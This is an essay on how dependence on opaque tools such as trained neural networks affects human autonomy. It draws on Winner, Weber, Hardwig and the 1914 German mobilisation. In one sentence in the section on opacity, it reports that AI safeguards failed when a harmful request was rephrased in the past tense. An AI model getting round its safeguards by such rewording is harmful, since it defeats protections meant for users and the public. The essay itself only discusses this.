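# Dependence on technology that no one understands, and what it does to human autonomy

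## What does it mean to depend on a tool that no one understands?

Technological dependence means relying on tools, machines or systems for things one could not do, or no longer does, without them. It is very old, and most of it troubles nobody. Almost everyone uses devices they could neither build nor explain, but until recently someone else, such as the smith, engineer or firm that made them, could nearly always explain them. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, translation services and image recognisers, are an exception, because even their makers cannot explain in any detail why they produce the outputs they do. Critics of technology, including Langdon Winner in the 1970s, had long worried that people who rely on machinery they do not understand end up with less say in their own lives, and this worry is harder to dismiss when nobody understands the machinery.

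A handsaw, a mobile phone and a trained neural network differ in how fully people can explain them. A carpenter can explain a handsaw in about as much detail as anyone could want. The teeth lean alternately left and right, which makes the cut slightly wider than the blade and keeps the blade from jamming. Teeth for cutting across the grain have points like small knives, and teeth for cutting along it are closer to chisels. A beginner can learn this in ten minutes and can tell without instruments when the saw is blunt.

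No single person can explain all of a mobile phone. The engineer who understands the antenna probably could not say how a chip factory etches transistors, and neither of them may know the code that draws the keyboard. But every part has people who understand it, because people designed it to do what it does. A patient owner could in principle go through the phone expert by expert and never reach a component at which everybody shrugs. (Recent phones do contain a few, namely the neural networks that tidy up photographs and take dictation.)

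Even a patient owner with full access to a trained neural network cannot work out how it does its task. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understood those lines and taught such things to students. After training, they could also read every number in the network and inspect every calculation, so in one sense they had a complete description of it, but they still could not say how it told a cat from a dog.

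The trouble comes from the way people make such a program. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing entry if the password is wrong, but nobody writes rules like that for a neural network's task. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the layer above. The weights start out more or less random, so the first outputs are rubbish. Training runs the network through a huge number of examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, until the outputs are good. No person picked the trained weights, and what the network has learned about cats isn't stored in any single one. General-purpose models now have billions or trillions of weights, according to the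 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. The makers do choose the overall design, the data and the training procedure. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares this to gardening in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A grower picks the species, the light and the trellis, but cannot predict the exact shape of the plant.

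Lillicrap and Kording doubted that better instruments would make neural networks understandable. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at noughts and crosses, though the game can run in 255,168 different ways. Nobody has found a short set of rules for judging a position in Go. Recognising everyday objects seems more like Go, because it depends on many facts that can't be derived from a formula, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. A network that recognises objects has to store these facts somehow. If understanding a network requires a compact description of it, understanding this kind may be impossible.

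They admitted they might be wrong, and the outlook is now less bleak. Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million recognisable concepts inside one medium-sized model, though he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more. The researchers could also trace how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, still rates such techniques as unreliable, and as misleading if used incorrectly. So there are partial explanations for some outputs of some models, which is much more than anyone had in 2019 but much less than the carpenter has.

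### Opacity and its degrees

The usual word for this condition is opacity. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that they cannot grasp why it produces its outputs. (The philosophers Durán and Formanek instead call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and survey every step of the justification.) Opacity comes in degrees and depends on the person. A phone is opaque to its owner but fairly transparent to the engineers who designed it. A tool has user opacity if its user cannot explain it but some expert can, and full opacity if nobody, including its makers, can explain its outputs.

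Vincent Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) draws the lines a little differently, starting from a person affected by a decision. Suppose a bank rejects a credit card application and tells the applicant only that the system has decided. If the bank could find out the reasons but does not care to, Müller calls the opacity shallow. It is a matter of power, and whoever has that power could end it. If the system relies on machine learning, the bank's own analysts may not know which pattern in the data led to the refusal. Müller calls this standard or "black box" opacity, and it corresponds to full opacity. Shallow opacity is one kind of user opacity, though phone owners live with plenty of user opacity that nobody imposes on them.

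Müller adds deep opacity, which no expert could remove. His case for it concerns data more than networks. He argues that what someone could ever learn from a dataset depends on methods nobody has invented yet and on other datasets that someone may one day combine with it. People have repeatedly released "anonymous" databases that others then de-anonymised. This is a good argument about privacy, but it does not show that the workings of a trained network will always be impossible to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes some AI systems as only "perhaps" opaque in principle. Full opacity today is enough to raise the worry about autonomy, whether or not deep opacity exists.

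Someone refused a credit card may still want to know why, even if the next application succeeds. According to Müller, people who ask the bank for a reason want a justification they could accept or contest, more than a causal explanation. He grants that humans are not very good at explaining their own decisions either, and that some philosophers see a double standard in asking more of machines.

Using, predicting, repairing and explaining a tool are different abilities that are easy to confuse, and people often have one without another. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants to know which button to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help. People can also predict things they can't explain, as sailors did with the tides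 long before Newton. Physicists know in principle how snowflakes grow but cannot say what the next one will look like. Even repair takes less understanding than one might think, since restarting a phone fixes many faults that its owner could not name.

People are also poor judges of which of these abilities they have. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then to write out, step by step, how four of them worked. When participants rated themselves again, their ratings fell. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures like cooking pasta. User opacity therefore affects devices much simpler than a mobile phone, and users mostly don't notice it.

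A neural network is very easy to use, since typing a question is often enough, but its makers mostly cannot explain its behavior, which makes it harder to predict and repair. They can measure how often it gets a certain kind of question right, but they cannot reliably tell in advance which answers will be wrong. They can retrain it or add a filter to stop some bad output, but without having located the cause, they cannot be sure they have removed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions safeguards that failed when someone put a harmful request in the past tense.

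### Autonomy, epistemic control and ground truth

A person is autonomous when they govern their life by their own judgement and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) sorts the usual requirements into two families, competence and authenticity. Competence covers the capacity to think rationally and control oneself. Authenticity means that the ends a person acts on are their own and do not come from manipulation. A woman who leaves a well-paid job to train as a nurse, because she wants to and has worked out that she can still pay the rent, meets both requirements. Her competence would be in doubt if she had got the sums badly wrong, and the choice would be less her own if a recruiter had played on her guilt.

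The same entry distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which is the ability to act without constraint. A phone that finds its owner a route home and an open pharmacy adds to the owner's freedom, but that doesn't show whether the owner is autonomous. Autonomy comes in degrees. Most adults have basic autonomy, which makes them responsible and able to speak for themselves, but few if any reach the ideal. A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one respect, like a smoker who cannot stop.

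Epistemic control is the ability to form, check and revise one's beliefs using methods one can assess. For example, a cook who doubts the oven dial can put a thermometer inside, find that the dial reads twenty degrees too high, and stop trusting it. In *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025), Mark Coeckelbergh uses a closely related term and argues that people can keep this ability in principle but find it harder to exercise. He imagines Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and now wants to shake off the belief. If the AI systems around her keep showing her correlations between skin colour and success without explaining the causes, keeping the belief takes less effort than revising it.

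Ground truth is how things are, as far as people can observe or measure it without relying on the system being judged. If a weather app shows sunshine, someone can check by putting a hand out of the window to feel for rain. Opening a second app that uses the same forecast would not be an independent check.

### The argument

These terms are enough to state the old worry as an argument.

Premise 1: To govern oneself, one must be able to foresee and correct the effects of the means one uses.

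Premise 2: This takes understanding of those means, or access to someone who understands them.

Premise 3: Tools are becoming such that nobody understands them.

Premise 4: Giving these tools up costs too much to be a real choice.

Conclusion: People govern themselves less.

If Premises 1 and 2 are right, people govern themselves fully only where they, or someone they can turn to, understand the means they use. Under Premise 3, a growing class of tools fails this condition, and under Premise 4, people can't solve the problem by giving those tools up. The argument depends on the second half of Premise 2, because without it mobile phones, and arguably zips, would also count as threats to autonomy.

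Premise 1 has the most intuitive support. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, compare tools by whether users can notice them failing. A broken shovel looks broken and feels wrong. A radiologist running an MRI scanner sees that the patient has stopped holding their breath, and pauses the scan. Pilots memorise what to do when a particular light comes on. In the Boeing 737 Max, they could not tell what was failing, and the result was fatal. AI systems mostly lack such signs. An image recogniser that depends too heavily on colour may label another bright yellow object a banana, and a user who does not know that it relies on colour cannot tell when to overrule it. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that people in this position cannot reliably track whether their decisions serve their own values.

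The same cases, though, show that Premise 2 is not obviously true. A pilot can act on a warning light without understanding the system behind it, and if AI systems came with equally good warnings, their users might foresee and correct errors without anybody understanding the network. One can reply that somebody understood the aircraft well enough to know where a light was needed. It is also unclear whether good warnings are possible for neural networks, since, as Buijsman and colleagues point out, tiny changes to an input can produce wildly wrong outputs with high confidence ratings.

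Premise 3 is a factual claim that could stop being true. Amodei calls the makers' lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That seems too strong, given that doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism, though aspirin has only a handful of effects, while a general-purpose model responds to whatever people type. Amodei also bet that within five to ten years researchers would have a reliable way of diagnosing problems in even very advanced models. If he is right, Premise 3 will need rewording, though diagnosing a fault takes less understanding than explaining an output.

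Premise 4 has the least support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI ethics lists dependence on smartphones among the worries about technology that proved broadly correct, and it mentions lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that customers stay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people may hand work to AI systems because it is convenient. Convenience is weaker than necessity, since people can give up a convenience. The premise looks stronger for people who never chose the tool, such as the applicant whose bank uses one, and for a firm whose competitors have all adopted it.

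Any loss of autonomy is a matter of degree and limited to particular areas of life, so using a chatbot does not make an adult unfit to sign a contract. Some losses are worth accepting. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who loses some of the ability to write code unaided but produces better code with an AI assistant. They see little to regret in that, but much more when people lose control over their decisions and values.

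## Why has complex technology been thought to take control from its users?

Philosophers used to think that people understand best what they have made themselves. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes argued that geometry is certain because people draw its lines and figures, and that a science of politics could be just as certain because people also make the state. His *Leviathan* describes the state as an artificial man that a good enough designer could know completely, even its soul. Giambattista Vico made a similar argument a century later. On this view, people should be able to understand their own machines, even if they cannot understand natural things such as the weather.

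In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner tried to show that this confidence had become misplaced. His chapter "Complexity and the Loss of Agency" is the classic statement of the worry about control. It begins with how little people know about the things around them and ends with an army its own ruler could not redirect and crimes for which nobody would take the blame. Winner counts armies, offices and railway timetables as technology, along with machines, and treats the people who work in them as parts. Some of his best examples are therefore about organisations, and it isn't always clear how far they apply to tools.

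### Ignorance that grows with knowledge

Winner measures ignorance by how much of the available knowledge a person or group does not grasp. By this measure, ignorance grows whenever knowledge grows faster than anyone can learn, and he mentions estimates that scientific knowledge was doubling every ten years. He grants that people in his day knew more than any earlier generation, but they could still be more ignorant in this sense, just as a doctor today may know ten times as much medicine as a doctor in 1850 and still know a smaller share of the field.

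This relative ignorance matters only when people depend on the things they know nothing about. Nobody is worse off because a library they never visit has bought more books. But Winner thinks that people nearly always do depend on things they know nothing about, since most of them cannot design, build or repair the devices their lives depend on.

Arthur Koestler, the novelist and essayist, had noticed the same thing in *The Act of Creation* and blamed the people themselves. He called someone who uses taps and light switches without any interest in the principles behind them an "urban barbarian". Winner accepts the description but thinks people don't understand their surroundings because there is far too much for anyone to master more than a tiny part, not because they refuse to learn. He is clearly right about the total, though Koestler has a point about the tap, since learning how one works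 would take only an evening. Winner moves some way back towards Koestler in his own last chapter, where he calls technology a "license to forget", because people invent a device so that they don't have to think about the problem again.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went much further than either of them. By technique he meant every method that people adopt for its efficiency, including machines, and he called it "a reality in itself, self-sufficient, with its special laws". If that is right, it hardly matters what anyone knows or wants. Winner saw that Ellul meant this at least partly literally, but did not adopt the view himself. He compared talk of autonomous technology to talk of the soul as a sceptic hears it, as a word for something people can't yet explain. He thought "autonomous technology" stood for the gap between the complicated things people meet every day and their ability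 to make sense of them. He also didn't think the course of technology was fixed, since people were sleepwalking and could wake up. Winner's claims are easier to test than Ellul's because they are about what people know and what they can do.

### From clerks to circuits

A society with many specialised parts, each linked to many others, has what Winner calls manifest social complexity. Someone understands each part, but nobody understands how they all fit together. For example, when a passenger booked a flight in 1950, a travel agent might telephone the airline, a clerk would write the passenger's name on a card, and another clerk would check the card against the seats left. The passenger knew little of this, but people carried out every step, and a stubborn passenger could have gone from desk to desk asking them questions.

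Electronics then moved such steps into machines. Winner calls this concealed electronic complexity, and his examples include banking, travel reservations and factory management. Booking becomes easier for the passenger, but the process behind it remains complicated and is now hidden. This is only user opacity, because the programmers of a 1970s reservation system could explain it, whereas a trained neural network is fully opaque.

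Winner argues that people who cannot check what they rely on have to take most of it on faith, and he calls their way of understanding the world "basically religious rather than scientific". He compares them unfavourably with newborn children, who at least work their way out of their confusion. "Religious" seems the wrong word, because someone who steps into a lift without knowing how it works has ridden in lifts hundreds of times and hardly ever heard of one falling. That is evidence, although an engineer would have better. But the passenger cannot tell whether this particular lift is about to fall, and this is what matters for an argument about control.

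Winner also writes as if people could once make sense of their whole world, but he doesn't show that they ever could. A medieval farmer understood the plough but didn't know why his cattle died. The difference now is that people made much of what they don't understand, which is surprising if Hobbes was right that we can understand what we make.

### Does anyone need the whole picture?

Most people would probably say they don't want to understand their plumbing. Winner considers at some length the objection that not knowing is a kind of freedom. People can run a waste disposal unit without understanding electricity, and fly without knowing how an airline is organised. They can spend the hours they save on work, travel or friends.

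He replies that these busy people are more passive than they look. They choose among products but have almost no influence over the design or operation of the systems that supply them. He thinks even members of the 1970s consumer movement wanted safe and healthy goods mainly so they could go back to not caring how producers made them.

That may well be true, but it does not answer the objection, because having no influence is different from having no understanding. A plumber understands the town's water supply much better than the neighbours do but has no more say in it. The neighbours can vote out a council that lets the pipes leak, even if they never learn any plumbing. The consumer movement counts against Winner here. He admits that its approach had already shaped consumer protection law, so people who could not have designed a safer product had still managed to get one. His claim is stronger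 if he means only that this freedom lasts as long as things work, since people who can't repair a broken boiler have to wait for someone who can.

Others hoped that new intellectual tools would help people see the whole again. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy spent many years on what he called general systems theory. He believed that physical, biological and social systems share some properties, and that scientists in each field would keep finding the same structures when they compared mathematical models of their systems. Anyone who knew these structures would then be able to begin understanding any field. But Bertalanffy became disillusioned because students were learning systems theory as one more technical specialty among hundreds. Winner also looked at other tools, including artificial intelligence, and found them all useful for certain tasks but not much help in seeing the whole.

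This was a fair account of the tools of 1977, but it is now out of date. A chatbot can explain a heat pump, a bond market or a vaccine to a lawyer at whatever level she likes. That relieves some of the ignorance that worried Winner, and it is closer to what Bertalanffy wanted than anything available in his lifetime. But she would also depend, in the way Winner described, on a system whose answers nobody can fully explain, and she could easily check only the parts she already knew something about.

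The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that nobody needed an overview. Under his alternative, which he called disjointed incrementalism, officials consider only policies that differ a little from existing ones, and each agency looks after its own concerns. If a roads department plans a bridge and overlooks its effect on fish, a fisheries agency or an angling club will object, the two sides will bargain, and the plan will change. If every important value has such a watchdog, the outcome can take account of more than any single planner could keep in mind. Lindblom claimed only that this system often does better than attempts to think of everything, not that every interest has a strong enough watchdog.

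Winner asks what guarantees that this bargaining ends well. He sees it as a version of Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own gain benefit society without intending to. He points out that modern cities are full of technical systems that people installed to improve things, but have also ended up with confusion and social ills on a colossal scale. He quotes Lindblom's own admission that societies can absorb certain kinds of change only if they happen slowly.

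This is the best of Winner's replies, because it relies on a condition Lindblom accepted. Small steps are fairly safe if people can see what one step has done before they take the next, and if they can undo it. Once change comes too fast for that, the argument for muddling through is much weaker. But Winner hasn't shown that an overview would work better, and he thought nobody could have one. Where Lindblom's conditions hold, they count against Premise 2, the claim that foresight and correction require understanding, because people can correct errors they can't explain by trying something small, watching the result and adjusting.

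### The Kaiser's trains

Winner's most striking example is the German army's mobilisation on 1 August 1914, which Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered and then tried to change the same day. The order started the Schlieffen plan for a war on two fronts, under which most of the army would attack France first. Winner takes the details from Barbara Tuchman's popular history of that summer. Each of the forty army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many again for its supplies. The planners had fixed how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time.

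Later that day a message from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. The Kaiser told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia instead. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because the arrangements had taken a year of intricate work and without them the army would arrive as a disorganised mob with no supplies. Winner concludes that the Kaiser knew only how to start the system, and found it "unstoppable even by his imperial command".

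Tuchman, however, gives evidence that the Germans could have halted the plan. Winner mentions this, but says only that it was no comfort to the Kaiser at the time. Her evidence includes a book by Hermann von Staabs, who had run the army's railway department. According to the military historian Peter Tsouras, Staabs learned of Moltke's answer only after the war and took it as an insult to his department. In 1925 he published the book to show that he could have moved four armies, a million men, to the east in ten days. But his pride was at stake, and nobody could test his timetable.

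The Kaiser's command also had more effect than Winner allows. Historydraft's *Wrong Information* reports that he insisted the army stay out of Luxembourg until a telegram from King George V made clear that there had been a misunderstanding, and only then let Moltke do what he wanted. According to WW2 Weapons' *Diary August 1, 1914*, one company had already crossed the border to seize a railway and telegraph junction, and Moltke lifted the Kaiser's ban at midnight. So the Kaiser, who wanted to turn the advance round because of a false report, could hold it up for an evening but couldn't reverse it.

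Germany had no plan for going east because Moltke had dropped the existing one in 1913. Mombauer (2016), in *Conclusion. Myths and Realities*, describes him as a constant advocate of war "the sooner the better". By the end of July, according to a German account on Onleihe (2020), Berlin had put itself in a bind much like the one Russia had created by mobilising earlier. When Moltke told the Kaiser in August 1914 that nobody could change Germany's war plan, it was rigid because he and others had already made it so.

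The railway staff understood the timetable very well but the Kaiser did not, so this is not a case of technology that no one understood. He could not tell whether "it cannot be done" was a fact about trains or the opinion of a general who had wanted this war for years, and Staabs, who might have told him, heard of the question only after the war. This supports the half of Premise 2 that requires access to someone who understands, but it also suggests that one expert with plans of his own may not be enough. Rigidity is a separate problem from opacity, because a plan can be almost impossible to change even when everybody understands it, and people may still be able to switch off a program that nobody understands.

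### When nobody did it

Winner's last argument is that large systems make it hard to tell who did what. A familiar small example is a wrong bank statement, where something must have gone wrong somewhere but finding out where isn't worth anyone's time. A presidential panel that examined the Pentagon in the late 1960s often could not discover who had made important decisions. Winner also discusses an official study of the bombing of North Vietnam, which found no adequate method for judging whether the bombing was achieving its aims.

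Winner then discusses two trials. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains to the Nazi death camps, pleaded that he had been a small cog in a vast system. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers said much the same about his part in the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, while the commanders above him said they could not have known what was happening in the field. Winner remarks that closeness to the deed and distance from it both served as excuses, and he calls complex systems "vast webs of extenuating circumstances".

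But the courts convicted both men, and it is hard to see why being part of a large organisation should have excused them, since each knew what he was doing. Winner's argument works better when the person acting doesn't know what he is doing. Winner describes the automated warfare that the United States was developing in Vietnam, in which a ground sensor could not distinguish a truck full of arms from a school bus. The operator sat in an air-conditioned trailer, perhaps hundreds of miles away, looking at blips. A retired general who had taken part in war games noticed that officers whose weapons killed at a distance were much more willing to call in enormous firepower. Winner says he knew of no rigorous study of this.

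Another of Winner's examples is brief but closer to present concerns. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, had argued that programmers might set up an evolving program whose limits they did not understand, and would then deserve neither full credit nor full responsibility for what it did. Winner supposed that Minsky had welcome surprises in mind, such as brilliant play at draughts, but asked what would happen if such a program turned out to be lethal and its programmers could honestly plead ignorance.

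This is the only place in the chapter where a tool is fully opaque, and the description fits a modern neural network rather well. Someone can still be responsible for what such a tool does. A dog's owner is responsible for a bite, even without being able to explain why the dog bit, because the owner chose to keep the dog and let it off the lead. Likewise, a person who decides to release a program or rely on it can answer for that decision. But they can't answer for a particular output the way the author of an ordinary program could, by showing which rule produced it and why the rule was there.

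### Do people hand control over, or do they have to?

Winner's case would be less troubling if people could stop using these tools. According to premise 4, they can't, at least not without giving up so much that they have no real choice. In *Technical Difficulties*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Dustin Gray (2020) argues that people willingly give up their autonomy for convenience and that nobody takes it from them, which seems to contradict premise 4. But a few pages later he writes that people use modern technology "because we have to". The two claims can hardly both be true of the same person and the same tool at the same time.

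His own examples suggest how to separate them. Jack is driving to work when he runs into heavy traffic and realizes he left his smartphone at home. Without it he can't look up another route, text his wife or check his email. He tries to find his own way, gets lost and ends up in a jam, partly because a crew is repairing a power line. Jill, a housewife for most of her life, needs a job after her husband loses his. She applies to be a receptionist and is sure she could do the work until the interviewer asks whether she can use a computer. She can't, and the firm has no time to teach her.

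Jack's morning does little to support Gray's argument. Nobody made Jack rely on the phone for directions. He handed that task over willingly and let his own skill lapse because it was convenient, and he could learn a second route to work over a weekend. The other drivers had their phones and were stuck in the same traffic.

Jill's position is different because she never chose anything. Other people took up computers, employers came to expect applicants to use them, and she could no longer get a job that she might once have got. Employers have always asked for skills; a receptionist in 1950, for example, had to be able to read. A short course might solve Jill's problem, but only by making her use the computer, so she would hardly be a counterexample to Premise 4.

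The two cases differ in the consequences of refusing and in who determines them. Using a tool is voluntary to the extent that a person could reasonably be expected to bear the consequences of doing without it. Jack can bear them, and most come from his own habits. Jill would lose her livelihood because of other people's choices. Similarly, when the first people at a concert stand up for a better view, those behind them have to stand to see anything at all. Gray has roughly this in mind when he compares technology to sediment, in which each device that comes into general use hardens into a layer that the next one builds on. His two statements then describe different stages, in which early users hand something over for convenience and later users do so because they have to.

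Gray overstates how far the second stage has progressed. He treats the spread of smartphones as a sign that people need them, citing Pew Research Center figures that 81 per cent of Americans owned one in 2019, up from 35 per cent in 2011. Popularity alone can't show need, since people also buy things in large numbers because they like them. In the same survey, only 53 per cent of Americans aged 65 or older had a smartphone, against 96 per cent of those under 30, so nearly half of the older group managed without one. Many of them were presumably retired and had no employer waiting for an answer, which again suggests that how hard it is to refuse a tool depends on a person's situation as well as on the tool.

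Older technologies support Premise 4 better than phones do. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, discussing Winner's later views in 2021, observes that technology limits freedom most pervasively by already being there. People argue over whether to permit new inventions, but they take cars, power plants and antibiotics as given. Hardly anyone remembers deciding to depend on electricity, and a household that gave it up would still have a landlord, a bank and a school that expected it to have power.

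To find out how much people depend on a device, Winner asks his students to go a week without one they use every day and write down what happens. He calls this epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who broke machines, though his students only stop using theirs for a while in order to learn. Jack would learn from the exercise whether he needs his phone or is merely used to it. Jill would learn much less, because a week without email is very different from a career without it. The exercise can't help a credit card applicant whose bank lets a program decide, because the applicant has no device to give up.

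Premise 4 is therefore false as a claim about technology in general. It holds for tools so common that the alternatives have gone, and for people who are subject to tools that somebody else has chosen. It fails for much of what people use every day. In those cases dependence may even be an exercise of autonomy, as when someone who could do their own accounts hires an accountant to spend the time on other things. This defence of dependence is weaker for people who never noticed that they were choosing, which is how Winner thought most dependence comes about. It is also harder to extend to society as a whole, since a person who adopts a tool for their own good reasons still makes it slightly harder for the next person to refuse.

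## Is it enough that someone else understands the tool?

Someone who rides a streetcar usually has no idea what makes it move, and does not need to. In *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) used this example to argue that modern people know less about their surroundings than a hunter in a tribal society knows about his. The hunter knows how he gets his food and how his tools work, whereas the passenger merely counts on the car to behave as it did yesterday. But the passenger believes that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". No spirits move the streetcar, so somebody could work out anything about it.

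This belief fills the role that Premise 2 gives to experts, which is to let people foresee and correct the effects of a tool they don't understand themselves. The passenger may never consult an expert, but a mechanic can find the fault if the car stops between stations, and inspectors can check the brakes before they fail. This helps the passenger only if the belief is true. Someone who wrongly believes that the company understands its brakes rides just as calmly but is in more danger.

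Weber's lecture includes a case where the belief was already doubtful. He bet that almost every economist in the hall would explain differently why money sometimes buys more and sometimes less. By late 1923 a loaf of bread in Germany cost billions of marks, and many officials and economists still blamed reparations and the exchange rate rather than the printing of money. Germans could find plenty of experts, but laymen could not easily tell which to believe. In such a case people can go only by how the thing has behaved so far, as a lift passenger does.

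How far the passenger's belief is true depends on how much of the technology other people understand. The passenger doesn't understand the streetcar, but an engineer at the depot can explain it. A large physics experiment has an expert for every part, but nobody understands all of it. An automated search found the parts of a trained neural network without anyone designing them, so there may be no expert to ask.

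### The illusion of explanatory depth

People can easily confuse being able to find something out with already knowing it. Rozenblit and Keil found that participants rated their understanding of zips and can openers lower after trying to explain them. The researchers called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. According to Wilson in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, they first taught everyone a scale from 1 to 7 using sample explanations of a crossbow, so participants knew that a 7 required far more than being able to fire one. Some may still have answered the easier question of whether they could use the device, which *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests is one source of the overconfidence.

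According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants also had to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and they read an expert's explanation before giving a final rating. General boastfulness can't explain the result, because it would have inflated their ratings for facts and film plots just as much.

It is less clear what the fall in ratings measures. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers et al. (2023) found that people who had tried to explain a zip also lowered their ratings of how well they understood snow formation, although explaining a zip doesn't reveal gaps in knowledge about snow. Wilson found that the fall spread from devices people had explained to devices they hadn't, and that some of it lasted a week. Part of the fall may therefore be a general loss of confidence. Wilson also mentions regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually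 high ratings to be closer to the average the second time, whatever happens in between.

Mistakes about real mechanisms are better evidence because they can be checked against a right answer. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to pick out where the chain goes on a bicycle. More than a quarter chose wrongly in one study and 43 per cent in another, NPR Illinois (2015) reports. One wrong option was a chain round both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. People with more experience of bicycles did better but still made mistakes. Keil (2010) writes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people trying to explain a flush toilet or a cylinder lock may come up with only one or two correct parts.

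One explanation of the illusion is that people don't keep their own knowledge apart from other people's. In an experiment Wilson cites, Sloman and Rabb invented phenomena and told participants that scientists understood them and that participants could easily look them up. This made participants rate their own understanding higher. The belief Weber described, that one could find out, had apparently turned into a feeling of knowing. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, which seems likely.

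These experiments also weaken the claim that earlier generations understood their tools. Locks and bicycles are older than the computer, and a bicycle's chain is in plain view, yet many people get it wrong. People who feel sure that farmers two centuries ago understood their ploughs are probably relying partly on a feeling that ploughs are easy to understand, and the experiments show that such feelings are unreliable. Weber's hunter is a better example because he made his own tools. If he strung his bow badly, he would find out when he shot the first arrow, whereas someone who buys a bicycle may never have to put the chain on. But even makers often knew how to do a thing without knowing why it worked. Smiths hardened steel by plunging it hot into water for well over two thousand years before chemists learned that this worked because of the carbon in the steel. Users have probably never understood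 their tools as well as Weber supposed, so the loss of that understanding can't by itself explain a loss of autonomy.

### Taking an expert's word

A smoker who believes that cigarettes cause lung cancer has almost certainly never seen the data. This is epistemic dependence, holding a belief because someone else has reasons for it that one lacks. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argued that the smoker is still rational if he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons, although many philosophers had assumed that a rational person needs evidence for a belief, and the smoker seems to have none. The smoker's reasons are about the researchers, and in particular about whether they have done the long and systematic work that the question needs.

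Hardwig thought this holds even if the layman could never do that work, judge it or follow it. He used himself as an example, since he believed in relativity but had tried and failed to master freshman calculus and could not read the books behind his belief. His best argument is that denying this leads to an absurd conclusion. A culture that learns more has more evidence than any one member can examine, so if only those who had examined the evidence believed rationally, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

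Kant told people to think for themselves. Hardwig called this a romantic ideal, because anyone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. He thought a patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading up on his illness. The patient may raise objections, but he has to let the doctor judge them, even if they still seem good to him afterwards.

Hardwig also claimed that the layman's reasons are not evidence that the belief is true. Ben Almassi rejects this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), and he seems right, at least in the ordinary sense of "evidence". If a doctor's diagnoses usually prove correct, her diagnosis of gout makes it more likely that the patient has gout, much as a high reading on a good thermometer makes a fever more likely. But Hardwig was right that a chain of people who believe one another has to end with someone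 who has examined the evidence. If everyone believed that smoking causes cancer only because others did, nobody would have a good reason to believe it.

The expert has to be competent and honest, and laymen are badly placed to test either. A patient may catch an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but to confirm a suspicion about an ordinary doctor he would generally have to know what doctors know. He can ask other doctors about her, but then he depends on them as well. Her honesty matters even more to him than to her colleagues, because he can't test a biased argument on its merits as they can. Hardwig therefore thinks a layman may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, covers for colleagues or won't admit a mistake. The Kaiser had such grounds for doubting Moltke, who had long wanted the war he said nobody could now redirect.

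### When dependence costs autonomy

Hardwig concluded that relying on experts undermines intellectual autonomy, by which he meant making up one's own mind. That is different from governing one's own life. Suppose a cardiologist tells a woman that her irregular heartbeat is harmless, and that a drug would stop it but leave her tired. She takes the doctor's word for this and then decides whether she would rather live with the irregular heartbeat or the tiredness. She uses her own judgement and values to make that decision, and would probably decide less well if she insisted on reading the heart trace herself. Hardwig comes close to this view when he says that he can choose where to be independent, though he can't be independent everywhere.

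How much control the patient keeps depends on whether she can choose, question and replace the expert. To choose, she needs access to more than one cardiologist and some sign of their quality that doesn't come from them. Her questions may not settle whether the cardiologist is right, but they can reveal how sure the cardiologist is, what the alternatives are and whether the clinic earns money from the drug.

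Replacing an expert works best where laymen can see the results. Hardwig believed a mechanic's claim that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. If it still stalled after the repair, he could take it to another garage without learning anything about carburettors. Hardwig gives this option too little weight, perhaps because he was mostly interested in what people should believe before they see the results. Results are not always so easy to judge. Someone who takes out a pension at thirty will not know for decades whether the adviser was any good, and a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway.

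Dependence on experts does reduce autonomy when people have no such remedies. The Kaiser, for example, had only one chief of staff to consult and a few hours to decide. A second opinion adds little if the specialists trained at the same school and share its mistakes. Hardwig grants that when the best experts disagree, a layman has no rational way to choose between them and must suspend judgement or guess. Experts can also decide people's goals for them, not just how to reach those goals. A cardiologist who prescribes a drug without mentioning that it causes tiredness has decided for her patient that the benefit is worth it.

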